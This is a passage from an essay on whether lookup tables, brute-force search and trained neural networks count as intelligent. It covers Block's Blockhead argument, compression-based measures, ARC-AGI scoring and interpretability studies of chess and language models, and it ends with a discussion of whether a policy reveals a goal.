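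For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. The agent therefore needs a more accurate policy to achieve longer goals. But if an agent is good only at goals it can reach with its next action, its choices put no useful limit on any of these probabilities.

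Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption in the theorem, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

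The theorem applies to any competent policy, whatever produces it, including a lookup table with a section for each goal. This counts against the idea that the table's success has nothing to do with how the world works. But in the proof, the person questioning the agent, not the agent itself, compares the answers and calculates p. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

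If the factory changed its wire supplier, a planner could update its value of q and recalculate its moves. The table doesn't contain q, so someone would have to work out its rows again.

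## Intelligence defined by economy of memory and computation

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out limits on memory and computation, which are central to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account. In a line that Block quotes, Newell and Simon described the job of intelligence as averting the constant threat of an "exponential explosion of search". A search explodes exponentially when each extra step of a task multiplies the work. If one more step takes ten times the resources, two more take 100 times and twenty more take 10^20 times. On this view, a chess player shows intelligence by finding a good move without examining every line of play.

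Exhaustive search clearly fails this standard, because it does nothing but examine every line. Whether the lookup table fails is less clear. If the table is a branching tree, the machine does hardly any searching, since it answers the judge's tenth message by following ten branches, one per message. The explosion is in the memory the table needs. The table therefore fails only if "search" includes storage, as it does for Block, who explains the explosion in terms of "computational resources" in general.

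### Dennett's amendment and Block's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was the respondent to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978, used Newell and Simon's idea to defend a mostly behavioural definition of intelligence. On the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. According to Block, Dennett accepted this definition.

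Block answers that anyone who sets a condition on how a system arrives at its replies has conceded psychologism. This is a good reply to a behaviourist, but it matters less to someone defending the orthogonality thesis, who need not defend behaviourism and only needs to know which machines count as intelligent.

Block also finds the word "averts" ambiguous. A system might avoid the explosion by using methods whose use of memory and computation never grows exponentially. Or it might only postpone the explosion, so that its resource use does grow exponentially but the task ends before the resources run out. If the definition requires a system to avoid the explosion, humans may fail it, because our minds may only postpone it. If postponing is enough, some version of Block's machine may pass.

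He thinks such a machine would have an easier job than people expect, because it would only have to do as well as a normal person. Normal people misread sentences, get bored and stop paying attention. Some would talk without listening from the start, and some would complain about the test in nearly every remark. A fairly small set of stored conversations, plus a few of ELIZA's tricks, might be enough to imitate someone like that.

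Block's last complaint is that the amendment is ad hoc. It excludes one counterexample, but another may turn up and need another amendment. The complaint seems unfair to Newell and Simon, who were describing what makes problems hard to solve, not trying to exclude Block's machine. But Block supports it with three more machines.

### Simulating a person, particle by particle

One of these machines starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how the particles respond to the light from the screen, up to the movements of your fingers on the keys, and a robot makes those movements. Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience and accepts that the calculation may be impossible for any computer. Another machine does the same with your neurons. The third works from a theory of your psychology, like the robot with the tiny Chinese-speaking person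 inside.

None of these machines needs exponentially more computation as a conversation gets longer. Simulating a second hour means solving the same equations again, so it takes about as much work as the first. The particle machine might use more computation in a second than every computer on Earth uses in a year, but Dennett's amendment limits only how fast the amount of computation grows. Block holds that the machine behaves as you do when you do philosophy, but is really computing trajectories.

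These examples are less convincing than the table. Block says only that the machines are "arguably" unintelligent, and that he has no space to make the case. He judges the table unintelligent because it does so little when it runs. A machine that simulates your neurons does a great deal, and its states affect one another in a pattern that follows the one in your brain. Many people who are sure that the table doesn't think would be unsure about the neuron machine, and some would say that it obviously thinks. So a defender of the amended definition can accept without much difficulty that the simulators are intelligent.

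### How long a table could keep talking

Whether a table can postpone the explosion "long enough" depends on physics. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out the limit in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*. He explains in a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, that he calculated how much information a region of space-time can hold and how fast the machine can retrieve it. He concluded that a memorising machine could not pass a Turing test lasting more than a few seconds, and he says he assumed only the laws of physics.

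A calculation much cruder than Shieber's suggests why the limit is so short. Suppose the judge could sensibly continue in 100 different ways at each word. After 40 words, which take 16 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, there would be 100^40 = 10^80 possible openings, about one for every atom in the observable universe.

If the machine must also start its reply within a second, a signal has to reach the right row and return in that time, so no row can be more than 150,000 kilometres away. A solid ball of that radius contains roughly 10^54 atoms. With one row per atom, the table runs out after 27 words, or about 11 seconds. If the judge had only ten sensible ways to continue at each word, it would run out after 54 words, or about 22 seconds.

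If a table stores only some of the possible conversations, the judge may choose one it lacks. A table with room for 10^54 of 10^80 equally likely openings has a 1 in 10^26 chance of containing the right one, and each further word makes that chance 100 times smaller. So a judge who talks freely for a minute and gets sensible answers throughout has excellent evidence, from the conversation alone, that the machine is not working from a table.

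This weakens one side of Block's dilemma. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* puts the memory in a human brain's synapses at 10^14 bits. A table of that size with 100-bit replies would have 10^12 rows, enough to cover the judge's first six words, whereas a person with the same storage can converse for decades. Even if human minds, like tables, only postpone the combinatorial explosion, they postpone it for so much longer that it is hard to see why the two should count as doing the same thing. Block's mixture of stored conversations and tricks escapes Shieber's argument, but only because it is no longer a pure memorising machine.

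Shieber's result does not affect Block's claim about the definition of intelligence, which needs only a logically possible machine. Block also considered the view that the behavioural definition is a law of psychology, which would make a physically impossible machine irrelevant. He replied that limits on storage come from physics. Human psychology might be just the same if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Likewise, there could be a world with our psychology where matter could store a giant table. If the table there replied sensibly without thinking, the definition would be false in a world with our psychological laws, so it can't be one of those laws.

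In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers what would follow if efficiency determined whether a program has a mind. For any test of limited length, some finite lookup table passes, so anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must mean that no program of reasonable size and speed can. Suppose someone says that the table has no mind but that a compact program with exactly the same replies does. On that view, the program has a mind because the resources it needs grow only as a fixed power of the length of the conversation, while those the table needs grow exponentially. Aaronson finds it remarkable that a distinction from computer science could matter in this way, and he declines to say whether it does.

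### Compression

In the late 1990s the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed that the Turing test should also require a machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. Compressing a body of facts requires finding regularities in it, which can then be applied to new cases. Block's table would fail this requirement because it stores every answer separately.

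Kang-Sin Choi, a researcher at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, turned a similar idea into a formula in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. A system's intelligence density is

I = log N / C

where C is the number of bits needed to write down the system's program and stored data, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one of them doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. The formula leaves out the memory that a system uses while it runs, so a person who does long multiplication on paper pays for the rules but not for the paper.

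For Block's machine, Choi uses the count of 10^400 possible 100-word conversations, so log N is about 1,300 bits. The machine stores a reply of about 1,300 bits for each conversation, so C is about 10^403 bits. The two figures of 1,300 cancel, so the density is about 10^−400, or one divided by the number of rows.

For multiplication, the formula gives a general method a much higher density than a large lookup table. A table of the products of one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, and its density is about 0.01. A table that goes up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and, at 7 bits each, a density of about 0.0002. (Choi prints 0.00005, which seems to be a slip but doesn't affect the point.) The school method needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, or 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits, its density is about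 6.6n/800, which passes 1 at around 120 digits and keeps rising.

Choi therefore looks at how the density changes as the task gets bigger. A system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of things it can do grows without limit, and it memorises if its description grows with the number of its outputs. Density at one size means much less, since a brain has a low density on any single task because it can do so many others.

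The criterion has an odd consequence for adder circuits, the parts of a chip that add numbers. An adder for 64-bit numbers needs about twice as many gates as one for 32-bit numbers, so C grows in proportion to log N and the density stays constant. Choi concludes that the adder computes sums but doesn't know addition. A short program that adds digit by digit does know addition, although both give the same answer to every sum that fits into the adder. The distinction makes more sense given that the program can apply one rule repeatedly and the circuit can't. If we put a small adder in a loop that feeds it one piece of a long number at a time, the whole system knows addition.

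Judging systems by what happens as a task grows without limit has a problem, because no real system can handle such a task. Block imagined that human memory might hold only two hundred years of conversation. His programmers could then join the ends of their stored conversations into loops of, say, a thousand years, and the machine could go on for ever with a finite table. Only a being with a far better memory would notice the repetition, and human conversation would seem just as repetitive to it. Choi avoids the problem by giving people an unlimited supply of paper. This is reasonable, but it means that a person "knows" multiplication only under an idealisation, and Block replied to his critics that such idealisations already separate the mechanisms of thought from the memory they use.

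Choi's density also has little to do with success, because its definition doesn't include correctness. A program that adds one to every product would score about as well as one that multiplies properly, and Choi calls such a system a poorly calibrated generaliser, not an unintelligent one. Density is also higher for more varied behaviour. However long the paperclip game lasts, a machine that plays perfectly can produce only four different sequences of actions, because the wire affects its choices only in the last two rounds, so its density stays tiny. The same planning program would score higher if its goal called for more varied behaviour. A measure of intelligence that depends so directly on the goal is of little use to a thesis that goals and intelligence vary separately.

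### Is exhaustive search intelligent?

Exhaustive search has a short program and needs little memory, so it does well on description length. Choi counts a chess engine as knowing chess, because the same program would work on a larger board. But exhaustive search needs an enormous amount of computation. A computer examining 10^18 positions a second since the Big Bang would have examined about 4 × 10^35 by now. The full chess table would need at least 10^150 entries, and a search that takes no shortcuts would have to examine at least as many lines of play. The table needs little computation but an enormous amount of memory, so it does better than the search on computation and worse on description length.

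| What the measure counts | Lookup table | Exhaustive search | Planner with good shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only (Legg and Hutter) | very good | very good | good |
| Length of the stored program and data (Dowe and Hájek, Choi) | very bad | good | good |
| Work done for each decision (Newell and Simon, read narrowly) | very good | very bad | good |
| Memory and work together (Dennett's amendment, as Block reads it) | very bad | very bad | good |

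Adding memory and computation into a single total could settle the disagreement, but someone would have to decide how much computation counts the same as one bit of storage. In the 20-round paperclip game, the table has 2,097,150 rows, and each needs only one bit to record "run" or "upgrade". Exhaustive search scores about 733 billion endings over the whole game. If storing one bit counts the same as scoring 350,000 endings, the two machines come out about equal. The search wins if a bit counts for more than that, and the table wins if it counts for less. The planner that has found the one-sentence rule beats both under any weighting.

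The same sentence shows that description length is a property of how a machine stores its policy, not of the policy itself. The 20-round table contains no information beyond that sentence, so it is highly compressible, as is any table that a short program can fill in by backward induction. The table scores badly because it stores the policy uncompressed, and decompressing the short description is the computation that exhaustive search repeats at every move.

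There is a good case for calling exhaustive search intelligent. It predicts and plans, as Bostrom's definition requires, and can do so for any goal and any environment whose rules it has. It also uses little memory, whereas Block considered simple processing over an enormous memory as a possible mark of unintelligent machines.

The case against brute-force search is that it never uses what it has learned about one option to save work on another. It examines ridiculous lines of play as carefully as sensible ones. Most of what people admire in a good chess player or engineer is the ability to see early what is not worth considering. A machine without that ability makes no progress in an environment as complex as ours, even if its program would work well with unlimited time.

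Which side is right depends on whether intelligence means what a method would achieve with unlimited resources or what it achieves with the resources it has. The word can mean either. But anyone who uses exhaustive search in the existence argument needs the first meaning, and so can't conclude much from it about machines with limited memory and computation.

### Brute force on the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of economy in 2019, defining general intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how skilled it is at any particular task. A chess lookup table filled in beforehand plays very well, but it acquired none of that skill itself. Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first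 grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

Memorised answers don't help because every puzzle is different, but brute-force search can solve some of them. Brute-force programs start with a library of operations written by hand, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. They try every possible combination of these operations, keep any that reproduces all the example pairs and apply it to the new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a solver of this kind beat 912 other teams to win the first competition in 2020. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the same approach dominated for the next three years.

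Enumeration like this runs into the exponential growth in possibilities that Newell and Simon described. With a library of 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps, 100 million of four steps and 10^20 of ten steps. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that require several rules applied in sequence. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. Longer chains of rules make enumeration much harder, but other methods struggled with them too, and the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles.

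*ARC-AGI-3* describes a subtler kind of brute force, done before the test begins. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the practice puzzles cover the space densely enough, little is left to work out during the test, as with a table filled in by backward induction. The foundation believes this has happened, by design or by accident. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's own code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code.

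### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and isn't told how to play or what counts as winning. The designers required random play of up to a million steps to fail on every level except the introductory one. They also used description length to check that the games differed enough from each other. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

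The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a system for playing the games, gives the score for each completed level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the upper-median number for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. The score for a level can't exceed 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

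Later levels count for more, with level 6 weighted six times as heavily as level 1. In a six-level game, an AI that finished the first three levels at the human pace and then got stuck would score 6/21, or about 29%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score about 7%. A further cap keeps its score from rising above 29% even if it finishes them faster, so fast play on some levels can offset slow play on others but not unfinished levels.

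The foundation says that this scoring penalises brute force, but it penalises only blind trial and error in the game, because reasoning steps and other internal operations aren't counted. An AI that had worked out the rules could simulate the game internally, try every sequence of moves there and then play the shortest one that wins. With five keys there are fewer than ten million sequences of ten moves. A game that also lets the player click on any cell is much harder to search, since there can be up to 4,102 possible actions at each turn and about 69 billion sequences of only three. But if the search succeeded, its size wouldn't affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore rewards economy of experience but, like Legg and Hutter's measure, puts no limit on how long an agent can calculate between moves.

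Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen fast. In March 2026 the AI news site The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed the four leading models at 0% to 0.37%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

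*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results announced on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the first model to do so. The extra 30 points or so came from better use of memory, since the model itself was the same. An AI that can't remember what it has worked out has to spend more moves working it out again.

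Some of the rise may come from scoring and practice. In March The Decoder described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players, and a cap of 1.0 on each level. That change seems far too small to explain a rise from under 1% to over 80%. Developers have also had months to train models on games of this type. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined familiar rules in an unfamiliar way. This fits with training on similar games but doesn't prove it.

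A system can match people in the number of moves it takes, whatever the computation for each move costs. The September run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task because the organisers regard cost as part of intelligence too, but the score itself doesn't include cost.

The competition for outside teams comes closer to limiting everything at once. Entries run for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 under those limits. Yi-Chia Chen came second and also won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. Only a few years earlier, brute-force enumeration had been the best method on the easier first version. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen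 KI ARC Prize*, says that Chen's system works out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples.

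## Stored answers and computed answers in trained neural networks

Even a very high score doesn't show whether a system worked out its answers or had stored something close to them. This question arises for neural networks because nobody writes the methods they use. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. The result could be a store of remembered answers, a general procedure or something in between. Researchers can look inside a network to find out, but Block's "richness" is too vague to guide the search.

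### What richness might be

Block also mentions in passing a fuller idea, which he calls plausible, that intelligence might consist in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to the senses and to one another. This would exclude the lookup table, where no belief acts on another, but to apply it to a machine we would have to know what counts as a belief in that machine.

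Another candidate is generalisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) links intelligence to applying limited experience to situations with a new structure. Everyday tables can't do this. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*. But Block's table and the optimal paperclip table have a row for every possible input, so they can't fail in this way. If we still say that they don't generalise, we must mean that they store a separate item for each case instead of using one item for many, which is a claim about what is inside them.

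Yetman's own proposal is about representations, internal states that stand in for something else, as a map of Toronto stands in for its streets. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for anything in a network between input and output. Under Yetman's stricter standard, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions.

1. Information: knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature, as smoke reduces uncertainty about fire.
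2. Exploitability: the system can use that information. Someone who could use a map only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit what it shows.
3. Behaviour: using the information makes possible behaviour that holds up when conditions change a little.
4. Role: the state is part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

If good and bad wire are equally likely, a state that always matches the wire carries 1 bit of information about it, a state that matches 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and a state set by a coin toss carries none.

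By this standard, even the paperclip table machine may contain a representation. It uses a record of the wire it has seen to find the right row. If someone changed the record from "good, good" to "good, bad", the machine would upgrade instead of running. But unlike a planner, the machine has nothing that represents the odds of good wire.

One could therefore also require that a system contain a model of its environment and use it to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues' theorem also holds for lookup tables, so it can't show that a system meets this requirement.

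### Are language models Blockheads?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, remark that OpenAI's GPT-4 can seem like a real instance of Block's thought experiment. Its training text probably contained trillions of words and word pieces, including dialogues by hundreds of millions of people. Earlier experiments showed that neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. If GPT-4 only retrieved stored text, its exam results would mean as little as those of a student who had found the answer key online.

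*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that leading commercial models can fill in hidden answer options from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, far more often than expected by chance. This indicates that the questions were in their training data.

Millière and Buckner suggest treating "it is only a Blockhead" as the hypothesis to refute. Psychologists who study animals have long taken a similar approach, first trying to explain clever behaviour through reflexes and simple learning. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can repeat long passages but also blend patterns from their training text into something new.

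Shieber's limit of a few seconds of conversation already rules out a literal Blockhead. The serious version of the hypothesis is that a model stores fragments and joins them. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data. Yetman points out that this may just describe the model's task, which is to produce likely continuations, or it may mean that the model does this by drawing on a stored table. Only the second reading conflicts with Yetman's view.

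Yetman calls a network a lookup table if its parameters explicitly encode input-output pairs, so that it retrieves answers instead of generating them. Such a network should fail on inputs unlike those it has stored. In an early test of this prediction, Li and colleagues in 2023 trained a network, Othello-GPT, on millions of move lists from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained it again with a quarter of the possible games left out. When they tested it on games of all kinds, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

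In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. To check that the model wasn't recalling memorised pairs, they also changed every code while preserving the relations between the colours, and the model scored 36%. These scores are modest, but the change should have lowered the score if the model had been recalling pairs.

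A critic can reply that the table is fuzzy. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that groups words by pairs of letters. It has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so it answers *chaton*. Yetman responds that the groups represent features of the input. That seems right, but it means that even a method about as shallow as ELIZA's can use representations, and nobody would call the translator intelligent for using them. Representation may be necessary for intelligence, but this example suggests that it isn't enough.

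Yetman doesn't claim that language models never use table lookup. They sometimes do, just as people sometimes recite by rote.

### Why researchers look inside

As Harwood noted about lookup tables, behaviour alone can't settle which method a system used. In Yetman's example, Maha picks up her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, similarly describes a robot that looks up what a particular person would say and could pass a standard psychological test of whether it understands that other people can have false beliefs. Bonard concludes that tests must target the steps between hearing a question and answering it.

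Researchers use probes and interventions to study what happens inside a network. A probe is a small program that predicts a feature of the input from the network's internal numbers, such as whether the text was in English or French. If a simple probe succeeds, the information is easy to extract, though the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the output changes to match.

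Nanda and colleagues used both methods on Othello-GPT in 2023. Their probe could read from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, the player's or the opponent's. When they changed the numbers so that one piece switched sides, the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board and used that representation to predict moves. But late in the game it often took a shortcut and computed its move before it had computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then.

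### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with search. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move after a single pass through its layers. Without any outside search, this network reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. It might do this with many rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or it might look ahead internally.

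Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found the first strong evidence of look-ahead. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied one square's numbers from that run into the original run, and measured how much the probability the network assigned to the right move fell.

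The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply mattered far more than most. Changing the network's numbers for that square in one of the middle layers typically reduced the right move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict that future move from the network's numbers with 92% accuracy. Look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

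Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of future moves in a chess network. The fifth move in the sequence, counting each side's moves separately, often mattered, while information about the seventh was faint. The network also evaluated more than one line of play, and when Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, it often chose the alternative. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

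Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then tested whether the network's final move reflects what it has computed, by reading off the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, since a probe could recover the player's follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

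The late layers favoured safe moves, but 87.3% of these 8,648 puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. The same change raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before. The researchers tested only one network, but they showed that its preference for safe moves caused many of the failures.

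Unlike Block's machine, which gives the right answer without calculating it, Leela calculates the right answer to these puzzles but gives a wrong one. So finding a good method inside a network doesn't prove that the method produces the network's output, and a network that gives a wrong answer may still contain the method.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company had released the previous October. They first reported the result in a methods paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and extended it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

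The researchers built a simplified copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that tend to respond to something a person can name. They traced which features influenced which others during an answer, then changed features in the real model to check the result. To learn what the addition features did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, the model followed two paths at once. One path used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits. One of its features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which indicated that the sum ended in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next nearest, 85, is 7 away, so a rough estimate is good enough.

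Lindsey and colleagues call the last-digit features "lookup table" features. The model had memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people do, and used them as one part of a calculation. A table of these sums takes 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, whereas a table of all the sums in the experiment would take 10,000.

The model also used that part in other places. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a likely end. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which dates volume 36 to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Unlike a row in Block's table, this feature affects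 any answer that needs the last digit of such a sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method they had found inside it. A system's own account of how it got an answer is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

The model mixed recall with reasoning on other tasks too. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. But it also had a more direct route to Austin that skipped Texas. In rhyming poems, it often picked the last word of a line before writing the line. When the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

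These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also disagree about what to call such processes. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues that found that networks do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could fit that description. But the rough estimate and the memorised digits combine to give exact answers to sums the model need not have stored, which is what should matter to a critic of lookup tables.

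### Facts and rules in one network

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) suggests that such mixtures are normal. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who simply applied them should make illegal moves about as rarely in strange positions as in familiar ones. The language models in the study made many more illegal moves as positions became less familiar, which the paper presents as its most robust evidence of a failure to generalise. The models may still have learned some of the rules, because a partial grasp of them, combined with familiar patterns, would have the same effect. Othello-GPT did much better on unseen games, perhaps because it trained only on Othello, while chess is a tiny part of a language model's training data.

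*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research in which language models patch together memories from partly overlapping passages instead of recalling one word for word. It also reports that the balance between memorised and new text depends on the task. In translation and reasoning, for example, models tend to produce more new text.

Learning theorists long treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, a sign that a model had fitted the noise in its data instead of the pattern. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats it as the foundation for generalisation. It cites a mathematical analysis by Farné and colleagues, *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), which shows that one network can memorise facts and learn rules at the same time. A capable system needs to do both. It must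 store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because no rule gives that answer, but storing every sum would be wasteful.

It is more useful to ask how large a system's stored pieces are compared with the questions, and how many different answers each piece helps to produce, than to ask whether the system contains a table. Block's machine is at one extreme of this scale. Claude 3.5 Haiku was far from that extreme when it added numbers, and closer to it when it repeated a passage from its training text. A system can be at different points on the scale for different tasks, and can even use both a shortcut and a longer calculation for the same question.

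Experiments can show where a real network falls on this scale, but not how far from Block's machine it must be to count as intelligent. Yetman takes no position on whether representations in language models amount to beliefs, thoughts or understanding. The four conditions also apply only to states that represent how things are, so states that direct a system towards an outcome would need a separate account.

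## Whether a lookup table has a goal

Every policy is optimal for many different goals, so we can't identify a machine's goal from its policy alone. This is a problem for premise 3 of the existence argument, which is that anything following the optimal policy for a goal has that goal as its final goal.

### Every policy is optimal for something

The three-round paperclip game has 64 possible histories, counting every combination of wire and actions. The 14-row table for making the most paperclips can produce only eight of them, one for each sequence of wire. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to those eight histories and 0 to the other 56. The table is certain to score 1. Any table that differs in even one row produces one of the other 56 histories for some sequence of wire, so its expected utility is lower. The original table is therefore the only optimal one for this utility function.

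We could write the same kind of utility function for the table even if someone had filled in its 14 rows by tossing coins. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a general version in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, in which an action earns 1 if the policy would take it after a given history and 0 otherwise. Armstrong remarks in his early draft that we can see any agent that makes finitely many decisions as maximising some utility function. He uses this to show how general utility functions are, but it also makes premise 3 nearly empty.

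A constant utility function is even less informative, because it values every history equally and so makes all 16,384 possible tables optimal. In a university lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mario Martin calls this the degenerate solution to the problem of working out a goal from behaviour. He adds that multiplying every reward by five does not change the behaviour either. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on this problem, therefore starts by describing the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

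Several sensible goals also fit the 14-row table equally well:

- to finish with as many paperclips as possible
- to make as many as possible in the last two rounds, ignoring the first
- to finish with as many as possible, where each ruined paperclip cancels out a hundred new ones.

The first-round upgrade is also the best move for the second goal, because it doubles the size of later runs. The third goal gives the same table because the machine never runs on bad wire and so never incurs the penalty. Taken literally, premise 3 implies that the table has all of these as final goals, along with the goal of obeying its own rows and a "goal" that treats all outcomes as equally good. Optimality alone can't pick out one of them, so we need a further standard for what counts as having a goal.

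Shah argues that coherence arguments don't show that any sufficiently capable AI must pursue goals, as some readers had concluded. Suppose you would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana and a third to swap the banana for an apple. You would end up where you started, three pennies poorer. Coherence arguments use examples like this to show that an agent that avoids such losses acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah replies that even a robot that only twitches does this, because its behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

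Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and defends the weaker claim in the paper's title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force could act on a system that revises its own preferences, or on people who keep replacing bad tables with better ones. It can't act on a finished table, because the table never changes.

### Similar outcomes from different starting points

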